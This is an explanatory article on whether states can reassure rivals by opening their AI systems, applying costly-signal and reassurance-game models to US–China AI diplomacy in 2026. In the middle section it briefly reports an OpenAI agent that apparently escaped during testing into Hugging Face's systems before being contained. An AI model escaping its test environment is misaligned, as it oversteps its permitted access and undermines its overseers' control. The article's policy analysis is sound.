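# Opening AI systems to a rival state as a costly signal of benign intent

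## Why is it hard for a peaceful state to prove it means no harm?

In international relations, reassurance means the actions a state takes to raise a rival's trust and so avoid a conflict that neither side needs. For example, a state may cut its army, sign a treaty or invite foreign inspectors onto its bases. A newer proposal is openness, in which a state with powerful artificial intelligence (AI) systems voluntarily gives a rival information about them, or access to them, so that the rival can judge what they are for. The state that opens its systems is the revealing state, and the rival that observes and judges is the receiving state.

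The theory behind the proposal is older than the current concern with AI. The political scientist Andrew Kydd (2000) modeled it mathematically, using costly signals, in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*. The policy researcher Miles Brundage gave an early statement of the AI problem in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, an essay that predates the US election of November 2024. He called for research and trials on how companies and militaries could show outsiders that their AI poses no significant danger to them. Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival in *Demonstrating Restraint*, the fullest recent treatment.

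### The security dilemma

Suppose state A fears cyberattacks on its power grid, so it builds an AI system that finds software flaws faster than any human team. A wants to patch its own networks, but its rival, state B, sees only that A can now find flaws quickly, and B's networks are full of them too. A can say the system is for defense, but it would say the same if it were preparing an attack. So B starts building its own system or considers preventive action, meaning force, sabotage or containment now to stop A from becoming too strong later. A sees this and concludes that its fear was justified.

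Peaceful states face a security dilemma. *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) describes how states with benign intentions compete for power to make themselves safer, make others less safe by doing so, and end up in conflict because they wrongly distrust each other.

Something close to the story of A and B happened in April 2026, when the American company Anthropic gave a group of organisations access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, under a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic says the programme aims to secure the world's most critical software. The launch partners include Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, but no Chinese organisation. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic itself was concerned that the model could make large-scale AI-driven cyberattacks more likely.

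By June, Chinese security firms and state-run universities were reshaping both their defensive and offensive capabilities in response to AI-driven cyber threats, according to a trade-press account, ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and Academic Institutions Mobilize Against AI-Driven Cyber Threats* (2026). *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (Stan, 2026) reported that in August Chinese officials privately feared that Mythos, which they could not obtain, might become an offensive weapon. In September, Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, wrote in the journal of the country's internet regulator that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber were signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in cyber capabilities. He did not allege that anyone had used either model against China, as *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) noted.

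As a minister, Chen may have had political reasons to sound alarmed in a published warning. But the complaint is about what the models can do, so a truthful account of Glasswing's purpose would not answer it. Tools that detect software vulnerabilities may also help attackers find and exploit them, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). A rival that sees such a tool learns little about whether its owner wants to defend or attack.

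AI also makes it hard for rivals to agree on who is ahead. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, observe that nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles, and that existing assessments of its capabilities are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments can therefore judge the balance of power differently, and each might enter a war believing it had a good chance of winning.

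### Types, trust and signals

Theorists of reassurance begin with a state's type, meaning its hidden preference. A benign state prefers mutual cooperation to exploiting its rival. A hostile state prefers exploitation. Both want to be safe, and both suffer if they cooperate while the other side does not. Yoder and Haynes illustrate the difference with these payoffs, where a higher number is a better result for the state concerned:

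| Outcome | Benign state | Hostile state |
|---|---|---|
| Both states cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| The state exploits a cooperating rival | 1 | 2 |
| Neither state cooperates | 0 | 0 |
| The rival exploits the state's cooperation | −1 | −1 |

In the AI case, cooperating might mean holding back from an arms race, and exploiting might mean racing ahead while the rival holds back. A hostile state does better by not cooperating, whatever its rival does. A benign state's best choice depends on which kind of state it faces. It doesn't know this, so it has to decide based on its trust, which is the probability it assigns to its rival being benign.

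Let *t* be the probability a benign state assigns to its rival also being benign, and suppose that a benign rival would cooperate and a hostile one would not. The state's average payoff is then 2*t* − (1 − *t*), or 3*t* − 1, if it cooperates and *t* if it refuses, so cooperating is better only if *t* is above one half. Two benign states that each put the chance at 40 percent will both refuse and get 0, although each could have had 2 if both had cooperated.

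The more damage exploitation would do, the more trust a benign state needs before it cooperates. If the loss were 5 instead of 1, it would need trust above five sixths. This matters for AI because some analysts expect the leading state to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to impose its will on others at little risk. A receiving state that believes them has a great deal to lose by trusting wrongly.

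A can change B's trust by doing something informative. The simplest thing A can do is declare that its intentions are peaceful, but a hostile A would declare the same, because this is cheap talk, a message its sender loses nothing by sending, whether it is true or false.

A needs a costly signal, an act that reveals its intent because a hostile state would lose more by it than a benign one would. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, stresses that the signal must be costly for a hypothetical dishonest sender but need not be for an honest one. If A lets B's engineers examine its flaw-finding system, for example, it gives up some secrecy whether it is benign or hostile, but a hostile A might also lose the surprise on which its attack depended.

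If that extra loss is enough to make every hostile state keep its systems closed while every benign state opens them, the result is a separating outcome, in which B can tell the two types apart by what they do. In a pooling outcome, both types act alike. If benign and hostile states would all admit the engineers, for example, B's trust stays at 40 percent after the visit. There are also cases in between. If four in five benign states would open their systems and only one in five hostile states would, an invitation should raise B's trust from 40 to about 73 percent, which is well short of certainty but above the one-half threshold.

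Benign and hostile states can also pool by both keeping their systems closed. A benign state may do so because it fears thieves, third countries or the receiving state itself. The receiving state then cannot treat closed systems as proof of hostility, so a hostile state can keep its own closed without revealing its intent.

### Reassurance and coercive bargaining

States do not always want to look harmless. In a quarrel over territory or trade, a government often wants its rival to think it cares intensely and will fight if it has to, since the rival may then concede more. Yoder calls this coercive bargaining, in which states are tempted to exaggerate the conflict between their goals and their rival's, and distinguishes it from reassurance, in which they are tempted to play that conflict down. Brundage allows that a military might likewise decide to make its AI systems seem more threatening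 for the sake of deterrence.

A state can bargain with a rival over known disputes while remaining unsure of the rival's broader intentions. In Yoder's example, the United States and China bargain over disputes such as Taiwan while Washington remains unsure whether a stronger China would uphold or challenge the existing economic order. Even a threat contains some reassurance, because "stop or I'll shoot" works only on someone who believes that stopping will prevent the shot.

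Yoder gives three conditions that must all hold before a state has reason to reassure a rival. The first is that the rival is uncertain about the state's goals. A signal won't help if the rival already knows the state is hostile, and it isn't needed if the rival already knows the state is benign.

The second is that the goals of the two states are not too far apart. The greediest states press their demands at once, even if this provokes open opposition, because they value what they want more than what they could gain by pretending to be peaceful. A more patient hostile state complicates reassurance because it cooperates while it is weak and plans to exploit its rival later.

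The third condition is that the receiving state can protect itself at the other's expense. If B could not hurt A, A would gain nothing by calming B's fears and would do better to look tough and collect concessions. This condition holds only in part for AI. Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks alone could eliminate a rival's AI programme. Striking data centres would be a desperate step because the two leading countries both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either going to war over activity that looks harmless. The researchers add that a government might still take that risk, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if the alternative were a rival with a decisive strategic advantage.

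B can also respond in milder ways than attacking, most obviously by racing. Brundage and Werner (2025) argue in *America First Meets Safety First* that if Beijing came to see American AI as a threat to the Communist Party's rule, it might cut corners on safety, speed up plans to invade Taiwan or put its resources behind a single national AI champion. They think reassurance would give Chinese leaders room to take precautions. An accident in a hurried Chinese programme could harm Americans too, so a benign A has something to gain from openness even if it never expects B to attack.

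Yoder concludes that reassuring a rival is systematically harder than convincing it of one's resolve. A leader who means to carry out a threat can publicly stake their reputation on it and lose nothing by doing so. But the usual methods of reassurance, such as cutting forces, leave even a benign state more exposed to its rival or to third parties, so benign states hesitate to use them and rely on weaker gestures that a hostile state can easily copy.

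The receiving state may also not know which issue a signal bears on. A hostile state has reason to present its unfriendly acts as concerning issues that matter little to the rival, and its friendly acts as concerning the important ones. AI makes this easier because the same model can write software, assist medical research and plan cyber operations. A state that opens its systems for one of these uses may have shown its rival nothing about the others.

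### Companies and the state

Most frontier AI developers in the United States, including Anthropic, are companies rather than parts of the government. Patell and Guest give three reasons why the distinction between these companies' products and a government's weapons matters less than it appears to. First, the government can buy strategic capabilities from companies that remain independent. The US Defense Department has already made awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with a ceiling of 200 million dollars. Second, the government and companies may grow closer. Third, adversaries may believe they have close ties even if they don't.

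As evidence for the third reason, they cite research on how Chinese military writers interpreted AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that surpassed human players at the board game Go. Those writers consistently linked DeepMind's abilities to American state power, although a private firm had built the program to play a game.

More recent events support this. In July 2026, Beijing called Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, a security back door, while US House committees were investigating American firms that used cheap Chinese models (Constantin, *China and the US now warn against each other's AI*, 2026). In September, Anthropic's chief executive published an essay urging Washington to curb China's AI capabilities, and the Chinese foreign ministry replied (AP, *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development*, 2026).

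A government that wants to reassure its rival may find that the AI systems worrying that rival belong to firms with trade secrets to protect and no duty to conduct diplomacy. A firm that opens its systems also cannot promise anything about what its government will do with them.

### What a state can open

Brundage sets out what outsiders would have to believe before regarding an AI developer as benign. They would need high confidence that it will not cause a catastrophe by accident, help others cause one or let anyone steal its technology, and that its statements about risks and the uses of its systems are complete and accurate. They would also need confidence that it is not planning to harm others, and that they would see signs of any change in time to act. Only this last belief concerns a state's type, because a developer can be careful and truthful about its safety tests and still serve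 a hostile government.

The evidence that a state could offer runs roughly from the least revealing to the most:

| What the state opens | What the receiving state gets |
|---|---|
| Published rules for model behaviour | A document, often called a model specification, that sets out how the developer intends the system to act and what it should refuse to do |
| Test results | The developer's own findings about what the system can do, including dangerous abilities such as finding software flaws |
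| Access for the rival's testers | The chance to put its own questions and tasks to the system |
| Training records | A history of how the developer made the system: the data, the computing power and the behaviour it rewarded |
| Weights | The numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine its behaviour; whoever holds them can run the model and alter it |
| Data-centre visits | A view of the buildings and chips, and so of what else the state might be training or running there |

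Brundage thinks rival militaries may eventually test one another's AI systems directly, since comparable things have happened with nuclear weapons, but he does not think the foundations for this exist yet. The main obstacle is that disclosing the information that would show a system is benign may also compromise security, privacy or intellectual property.

The order in the table is approximate, because the last two items give evidence about different things. Weights show a great deal about one system but nothing about any other. A visit to a data centre may show little about a particular model, but it can help B judge whether A has the capacity for projects it has not mentioned. Brundage argues that unless outsiders can rule out large secret projects, they will go on suspecting a rival government or military even after it has shown some of its systems to be benign.

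## Why do cheap gestures fail to persuade a rival?

Governments often try to reassure each other with gestures that require almost no sacrifice, such as declarations of peaceful intent, friendly summits and agreements to hold talks. But a hostile state wants its rival's trust as much as a benign one does. With the payoffs given earlier, a benign state gets 2 by cooperating with a rival that cooperates, and a hostile state gets 2 by exploiting one. Both types get 0 if neither side cooperates, so each gains 2 from being trusted.

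A peaceful declaration fails to persuade rivals because a hostile state can make one without giving anything up. If rivals believed such declarations, every hostile state would make one to exploit them. Rivals would soon expect this and stop believing the declarations.

### How far a gesture should move trust

Bayes' rule gives the trust that a receiving state should have after it sees a gesture. Let *t* be its trust beforehand, *b* the share of benign states that would make the gesture and *h* the share of hostile states that would. Its new trust is then:

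*tb* / (*tb* + (1 − *t*)*h*)

Suppose a state thinks there is a 30 percent chance that its rival is benign. If 95 percent of benign states and 90 percent of hostile ones would make a gesture, seeing it raises that estimate only to 31 percent, or 0.285 / (0.285 + 0.63). If 60 percent of benign states and 10 percent of hostile ones would make it, the estimate rises to 72 percent, or 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.07). The second gesture is far more informative, even though fewer benign states would make it, because hostile states mostly avoid it. How much a gesture raises trust depends on the ratio of the benign percentage to the hostile one, which is about 1.06 in the first case and 6 in the second.

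The cheap gesture leaves the rival's trust well below the one-half threshold for cooperating. The costlier gesture raises trust above that threshold, but not far enough if the damage from exploitation raises the threshold to five sixths.

Repeating the gesture doesn't help much either. Even if each gesture were independent evidence, it would take 16 to raise trust from 30 percent to above 50 percent. In practice, a hostile state willing to make one gesture is probably willing to make all 16.

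The same arithmetic shows why governments keep making gestures that barely persuade a rival. Making the gesture raises the rival's trust by only one point from 30 percent, but leaving it out should lower that trust to about 18 percent, because hostile states are twice as likely as benign ones to leave it out.

A deed can be no more persuasive than a declaration if the state would have wanted to do it anyway. Yoder gives the example of China in the early 2000s, which had not yet seriously tried to revise the international order. But cooperating with American-led institutions also helped China avoid containment and keep its economy growing, so a hostile China would have had strong reasons to do the same. American observers knew this, and Washington, uncertain about China's intentions, hedged and competed.

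### When talk fails between states that both want peace

Acharya and Ramsay (2013), in *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma*, show that talk can fail even when states don't hide their preferences. In their model, two countries choose whether to cooperate without being sure whether military technology favours attack or defence. If it favours attack, each does best by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does. If it favours defence, each would rather return cooperation than exploit it.

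In one version of the model, the first country measures the balance between attack and defence exactly, while the second country's reading may be off by a small amount, say up to one point, in either direction. A balance above zero favours defence. Each country thinks the other's reading is equally likely to lie anywhere within one point of its own.

Suppose that when defence has the advantage, mutual cooperation is worth 4 to each country, exploiting a cooperative rival 3, mutual refusal 2 and being exploited 0. A country should then cooperate only if it is at least two-thirds sure that its rival will. The argument proceeds as follows:

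1. A country with a reading below −1 is certain that attack has the advantage, so it refuses.
2. Its rival must therefore be two-thirds sure that the first country's reading is above −1. This takes a reading of at least −2/3, so countries with lower readings refuse too.
3. Each country must now be two-thirds sure that the other's reading is above −2/3, which takes a reading of at least −1/3.
4. The next round raises the bar to 0, the one after that to 1/3, and so on without end.

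After *n* further rounds, the bar is *nξ*(2*p* − 1) − 2*ξ*(1 − *p*), where *ξ* is the largest error and *p* is the confidence a country needs. If *p* is above one half, the bar rises without limit, so no reading is high enough for cooperation. A country with a reading of 10 is certain that defence has the advantage, certain that its rival is certain of this, and so on through several more layers, but it still refuses to cooperate. Acharya and Ramsay offer the chain as a metaphor for leaders' deep suspicions about how their rivals see them, not as a claim that leaders reason through endless layers.

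They then let the countries talk before they choose. They assume that each country wants the other to cooperate whatever it plans to do itself, so a country that intends to refuse will send whichever message is most likely to win cooperation. In this version of the model, talk changes nothing if only one side speaks, even if it can choose from a great many messages. Talk also changes nothing if both sides speak and each has two possible messages, provided that a country gains little by returning cooperation instead of exploiting it.

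Acharya and Ramsay say their result is not general. In other economists' models, where states are unsure of each other's costs of arming, talk can make cooperation more likely. They think their model fits the period before the First World War, when governments were unsure how much an attacker would gain, but not the period before the Second, when Germany really was dissatisfied with its position. Rivals in AI may face both problems, since they doubt each other's intentions and don't know whether AI will favour attackers or defenders.

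The model also covers only cheap talk. Acharya and Ramsay leave open whether costly signals would work, though they suspect they would in many situations. Their result is therefore a reason to look for something stronger than talk, not proof that reassurance is impossible.

### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

In 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi both affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) points out that neither government made its restraint depend on the other's. Each already thought the policy was a good idea, and they negotiated only the timing and context of the announcement. A hostile state has no more reason than a benign one to let software start a nuclear war, so neither side could learn much about the other's intentions from the statement.

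In May 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to open an official dialogue on AI. In September, during Xi's visit to Washington, the two governments confirmed the dialogue and agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their announcements side by side, and they are nearly identical except that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence". ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs.

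The dialogue took little more than officials' time on each side. According to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), it involves exchanges on how to test models but no commitment to slow AI development. A hostile state might even be more eager to attend than a benign one, because it could learn how its rival finds dangerous abilities in AI models.

Announcing the incident channel also risked little. In mid-November, public statements still did not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Using the channel could be much riskier, because a government that promptly warned its rival about an escaped AI agent would be admitting a failure and perhaps exposing a weakness. Beijing would learn more from one such warning than from the agreement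 to create the channel.

In September, Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, while Xi urged safeguards, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Xi was not necessarily giving up more than Trump. If China is behind at the frontier, limits on frontier AI would hold back the United States more, so even a hostile China would welcome them.

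The US and Chinese leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, as BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported. They talked about superintelligence without discussing what it meant. The agreement contained no specific rules, so neither leader had given up anything.

The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi had also agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions made with AI, and he counted this among the trip's major achievements (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). By 28 November, neither side had explained how this would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

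Real human control could put a military at a disadvantage, since one that waits for people to decide may act more slowly than one that doesn't. But a state accepts this disadvantage only if it keeps its promise of human control, and its rival has no way to check. A hostile state could therefore make the promise as easily as a benign one. Without a published explanation, the two sides could also disagree about whether an officer who approves hundreds of targets an hour is "involved".

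Meanwhile, Washington tightened its limits on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before the Shenzhen meeting, according to BigGo Finance. Such limits cost American firms sales, so Beijing has reason to give them more weight than a friendly communiqué. Before the September summit, Xiao Qian, a security scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, had warned in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) that Washington wanted to discuss shared risks while expanding sanctions and export controls. Beijing asked for substantive technical talks but didn't publish a clear agenda for them.

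Before the September talks, a post by the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV asked for more than a gesture. It demanded that the United States first prove its rules were equally effective against its own companies, and suggested that Washington investigate those companies, subject them to outside audits and publish the rules they use to identify dangerous models. The Center for American Progress, in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), replies that Washington has already done most of this. Washington had forced Anthropic to take its Mythos and Fable models off the market for weeks and persuaded OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, and an Illinois law will require independent audits from 2028.

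These measures cost American companies money, but they were poor reassurance. The order against Anthropic restricted foreign access to its models, so Beijing could take it as an attempt to keep a powerful tool in American hands. The federal framework for reviewing new models is also secret, so a rival state cannot draw conclusions from its rules.

### Can the threat of punishment make a promise costly?

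Voters, allies or other observers may punish a leader for breaking a public promise, even if making it required no sacrifice. Political scientists call this punishment audience costs. Such a promise would be an ideal way to reassure a rival, because it would burden only a hostile leader, who would have to give up the planned attack or suffer for it at home.

*Decoding Intentions*, an October 2023 brief from CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, applied this idea to AI. CSET defined costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender pays a price if it fails to follow through, and described four kinds:

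| Kind of signal | When the state pays | CSET's examples for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it breaks its commitment | Public policy statements, votes in international bodies, promises to test models |
| Sunk costs | At the start | Licensing rules, large investments in testing facilities |
| Instalment costs | Over time | Continuing verification of AI systems, accounting for chips in data centres |
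| Reducible costs | At the start, with a chance of recovering some of it later | Investment in models whose workings people can interpret |

Public promises belong in the first row only if someone will punish a leader for breaking them. Yoder doubts this happens often in reassurance. Voters tend to care about their country's reputation for standing firm, and they are more likely to punish a leader for making concessions than for showing strength. A leader who breaks a promise to a disliked rival may lose nothing and might even gain support.

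The experimental evidence is mixed but leans towards Yoder's view. Participants in these studies typically read about a leader who makes a commitment and breaks it, and then judge the leader. Levy and colleagues in 2015 and Quek in 2017 found that audience costs could support an assurance as well as a threat. But Takei and Paolino failed to replicate those findings in 2023 and found no audience costs for assurances. Other experiments have found some punishment for broken assurances, but less than for broken threats.

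Yoder adds that the two earlier studies simulated crises, in which a leader pairs an assurance with a threat. An AI pledge would have to last for years, and later leaders may not feel bound by a predecessor's words. Even if the original findings had held up, they would not show that voters in 2035 would punish a president for breaking a promise made in Shenzhen in 2026. Voters would also have to find out about the breach, which might be inside a classified weapons system.

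Allies could instead punish a state that broke its word to a rival. They might doubt its promises to them and look for protection elsewhere. Yoder thinks this works only under narrow conditions. The allies must matter to the state, have a realistic alternative and disapprove of the breach. American allies that also fear China might not object if Washington dropped a promise to Beijing.

Hawkish opinion makes a serious assurance politically difficult to offer and easy to break. MacCarthy and Schonander quote the industry analyst Paul Triolo, who says that giving Chinese institutions access to the latest American models, even for defensive purposes, is "politically radioactive" in the United States. A president with benign intent may therefore make only vague statements.

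### What cheap communication can do

A very small increase in trust is sometimes enough to make a state cooperate. Suppose a benign state thinks there is a 49 percent chance that its rival is benign. If the rival makes the weak gesture described earlier, which 95 percent of benign states and 90 percent of hostile ones would make, that estimate rises to just over 50 percent, and the state chooses to cooperate. Talk can also help two states that half trust each other to settle practical matters, such as who will move first and what counts as a violation. Talk helps much less when each state starts out seeing only a 10 percent chance that the other is benign.

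Messages that take little effort or sacrifice to send can also be believable when they concern something other than whether the sender is hostile. The Center for American Progress argues that talks about losing control of AI require both governments to understand the danger, but not to trust each other. Neither a hostile government nor a benign one wants a runaway system, so either might honestly warn its rival about one. Xiao cites an OpenAI agent that reportedly escaped during testing into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An openly available Chinese model helped to contain it.

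Xiao worries that a rival could mistake an AI failure for a deliberate attack and retaliate. An incident channel would let the responsible state explain quickly, but a state that had launched a real attack would also have reason to call it an accident. Whether the rival believes the explanation therefore still depends partly on how much it trusts the other state.

Even so, setting up the channel in calm times makes it easier to send costlier signals later. Xiao suggests starting with designated emergency contacts in each government, which could grow into firmer crisis arrangements. MacCarthy and Schonander want technical experts to meet regularly without bargaining, and would postpone discussion of red lines and limits on releasing models until the two sides have built some confidence. They also warn that even modest talks can go wrong. At a meeting in Geneva in May 2024, the Americans sent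 technical experts while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign-policy officials, and the discussion drifted into politics and trade.

The Center for American Progress proposes that American officials begin by briefing their Chinese counterparts on the Hugging Face incident and taking questions. This would be harder for the Americans than making a declaration, because they would have to discuss how one of their leading companies lost control of its own system.

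## When does a costly act separate benign states from hostile ones?

An act separates benign states from hostile ones if it costs a benign state less than the rival's trust is worth, and costs a hostile state more. Suppose the rival's trust is worth 10 billion dollars to either type of state. Opening a military AI system to the rival's engineers would cost a benign state 4 billion, because some of its technology would leak. It would cost a hostile state 15 billion, because the engineers would also discover its plans for an attack. Only a benign state would then open the system, so the rival can trust a state that does.

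Suppose being believed benign is worth 10 billion dollars to either type of state. If opening its AI systems cost a benign state 4 billion and a hostile state 8 billion, both would do it, and if the costs were 12 and 15 billion, neither would. A high cost doesn't separate the two types if it is the same for both. Publicly burning 9 billion dollars wouldn't show that a state was benign, because a hostile state would also spend that much to be believed.

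### Kydd's reassurance game

Andrew Kydd modelled this test mathematically. In *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024) credit his 1997 and 2005 work with formalising the older idea that fear alone can drive peaceful states into conflict. In a model where each state chooses only once, it cannot act on what it learns about its rival. The reassurance game adds a second round, and Yoder and Haynes describe it as follows.

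Two states each decide whether to cooperate or refuse, without seeing the other's choice. Each then sees what the other did, revises its trust, and chooses again. The second round uses the payoffs given earlier, in which a benign state does best when both cooperate and a hostile state does best by exploiting its rival. The first round multiplies these payoffs by *a*, the stakes. If *a* is 0.2, the first-round payoffs are a fifth as large as those in the second.

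Each state knows its own type and begins with trust *t* in the other. Yoder and Haynes assume the two levels of trust are equal for convenience, and report that Kydd reached the same main results without this assumption.

Suppose benign states cooperate in the first round and hostile states refuse. This pattern is an equilibrium if no state would do better by choosing differently.

Under this pattern, a state that cooperates in the first round is taken to be benign. With probability *t* its rival is also benign and cooperates in the second round, so the state gets 2, either by cooperating if it is benign or by exploiting the rival if it is hostile. If the rival is hostile, the state gets 0 in the second round. A state that refuses to cooperate in the first round gets 0 in the second regardless of its rival's type, because even a benign rival will no longer cooperate with it. Being trusted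 therefore has an expected value of 2*t* for either type.

The cost of cooperating in the first round does differ between the types:

| | If the rival cooperates | If the rival refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Benign state | Gains *a* by cooperating (2*a* instead of *a*) | Loses *a* by cooperating (−*a* instead of 0) |
| Hostile state | Loses *a* by cooperating (*a* instead of 2*a*) | Loses *a* by cooperating (−*a* instead of 0) |

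A hostile state that opens its AI systems loses *a* whatever its rival does. It will refuse to open them, as the pattern requires, only if *a* is at least 2*t*, the value of being trusted.

A benign state that cooperates gains *a* with probability *t* and loses *a* with probability 1 − *t*, so its average loss is *a*(1 − 2*t*). It will cooperate if this loss is no more than 2*t*. When *t* is at least one half, the average loss is zero or less, so the state will always cooperate. When *t* is below one half, it will cooperate only if the stakes, *a*, are no higher than 2*t*/(1 − 2*t*).

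| Trust | Lowest stakes that separate the types | Highest stakes that separate the types |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 10% | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| 20% | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 33% | 0.67 | 2.00 |
| 40% | 0.80 | 4.00 |
| 50% | 1.00 | No limit |
| 67% | 1.33 | No limit |

However low trust is, some range of stakes will separate benign states from hostile ones, because the upper limit of the range is the lower limit divided by a number smaller than 1. But the range narrows quickly as trust falls. The upper limit is three times the lower one when trust is one third, 25 percent larger when trust is 10 percent, and only about 2 percent larger when trust is 1 percent.

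The lower limit on the sacrifice falls along with trust. A state that thinks its rival is probably hostile expects little reward for looking benign, because a hostile rival will refuse in the second round anyway. A small sacrifice is then enough to stop a hostile state from pretending to be benign.

These limits agree with the predictions that Yoder and Haynes list for 18 combinations of trust and stakes. Their dollar payoffs are the same numbers plus one, divided by three, which leaves the limits unchanged. They predict separation at stakes of 0.8 and 1 when trust is one third, at stakes of 1 and 2 when trust is one half, and only at stakes of 2 when trust is two thirds. Two of the combinations lie exactly on a limit, where one type of state is indifferent between cooperating and refusing. At trust of one third and stakes of 2, that type is the benign state, and they count the case as refusal.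 At trust of one half and stakes of 1, it is the hostile state, and they count the case as separation.

If the stakes are above the range, benign states refuse along with hostile ones, and nobody learns anything. Below the range, the outcome depends on trust. When trust is above one half, hostile states cooperate in the first round so that they can exploit their rivals in the second, and benign states keep cooperating because they already trusted their rivals enough. When trust is lower, only some hostile states imitate benign ones. Cooperation then raises trust a little, and benign states sometimes cooperate again in the second round and are exploited.

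Kydd's central result is that reassurance can work if benign states are willing to risk more for mutual cooperation than hostile states are. Taking this risk differs from accepting a fixed loss, because a benign state that cooperates comes out ahead in both rounds if its rival is also benign.

Stakes in the right range make it possible to separate benign states from hostile ones, but they don't guarantee it. If every state expects every other to refuse to cooperate in both rounds, none gains by cooperating alone. Kydd sets this outcome aside, as do Yoder and Haynes, because states that trust each other enough should be able to settle on an outcome that is better for both. That assumption is reasonable for players with no shared history, but less so for two governments that have refused to cooperate for decades.

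### What the stakes are in AI

In AI, the stakes are roughly the harm a rival could do with what a state has opened, compared with the harm it could do by cheating on a larger agreement later. Suppose states A and B might eventually agree to limit the training of powerful models, and A would fall two years behind if B secretly broke the agreement. If A thinks there is a 10 percent chance that B is benign, A's first act of openness should put about five to six months of its lead at risk. A hostile A might also open up if the risk were smaller, and a benign A wouldn't if it were larger. If A put the chance that B is benign at one third, the range would be 16 months to four years.

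These figures depend on the payoffs in the example, and no government could measure its own payoffs that precisely. The comparison also leaves out a difference from Kydd's game, in which a hostile state loses more by cooperating because it gives up a chance to exploit its rival. Opening an AI system doesn't automatically remove that chance. A hostile A could give B a model's weights, accept the risk that B would copy its methods, and still attack B's power grid a week later.

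The difference matters most when only one side opens its systems. Let *x* be the harm that a hostile B would do with its access. Benign and hostile types of A both expect to lose (1 − *t*)*x* by opening, and being trusted is worth 2*t* to both. Because the two types face the same expected loss and gain, no value of *x* can make benign states open up and hostile states stay closed. To separate them, opening must also cause a loss that only a hostile A suffers, such as the exposure of a secret attack plan. If trust (*t*) is 10 percent and *x* is 0.1, the expected harm is 0.09 and being trusted is worth 0.20, so the further loss would have to be at least 0.11 to deter a hostile A from opening.

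Timing is another difference. In Yoder and Haynes's game, both states move at once, but B might wait to see whether A opens its systems before deciding whether to open its own. A hostile A then has less to lose by opening up, because if it stays closed, B will too, and A never gets to exploit an open rival.

Waiting also makes B's answer harder to interpret. Suppose A's openness has convinced B that A is benign, and that a friendly answer would win A's trust. A hostile B can exploit A immediately and gain 2*a*, or it can open its own systems in return, gaining *a* now and another 2 when it exploits A in the larger round. Opening its systems is the better choice unless *a* is at least 2, which would make the first step at least twice as important as the second. After an ordinary first step, A should therefore expect a friendly answer from either type of rival.

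When states take turns, the second one may also misread what the first did. Acemoglu and Wolitzky distinguish three kinds of uncertainty that can lead to conflict. Mistrust is doubt about a rival's preferences or capabilities, misperception is a mistaken view of its actions, and misunderstanding is doubt about what the rival has seen or now believes. For example, A might lock part of a system to protect a trade secret, and B's engineers might conclude that the locked part contains a weapon. If they go home without saying so, A will think the visit went well and won't know why B has turned hostile.

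In Kydd's single-round model, needless conflict between benign states should make up a small share of all conflicts, especially as information improves. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's repeated game, such conflict can remain common even when misperceptions become extremely rare. Cooperation eventually returns if both sides know that a misperception has occurred, but a private misperception can trap them in conflict. Visitors and hosts therefore have a reason to agree on a record of each inspection before the visitors leave.

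### Are signals always too cheap or too risky?

Offensive realists, who hold that great powers must assume the worst about each other, doubt that useful signals exist. In *Competition Under the Security Dilemma*, Rosato argues that great powers always face the security dilemma and that it almost invariably makes them compete. Yoder and Haynes attribute the objection to signaling to Rosato and Evan Montgomery, and call it a "Goldilocks problem". The objection is that a cooperative act is too dangerous even for a benign state when states feel insecure, but safe enough for a hostile state to copy when exploitation is difficult or unlikely.

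Montgomery (2006) concludes in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma* that states can reveal their motives safely only when offensive and defensive weapons are distinguishable and neither has the advantage. If defence has the advantage, even hostile states will adopt defensive weapons, so a benign state must make large concessions to stand out.

AI seems to fail this condition, since the same system can find software flaws for an attacker or a defender. So a state cannot prove much by choosing to build one AI system instead of another. Openness might solve part of this problem, because two states with identical flaw-finding systems could have very different records of use. One might send the flaws to software makers for repair, while the other saves them for an attack.

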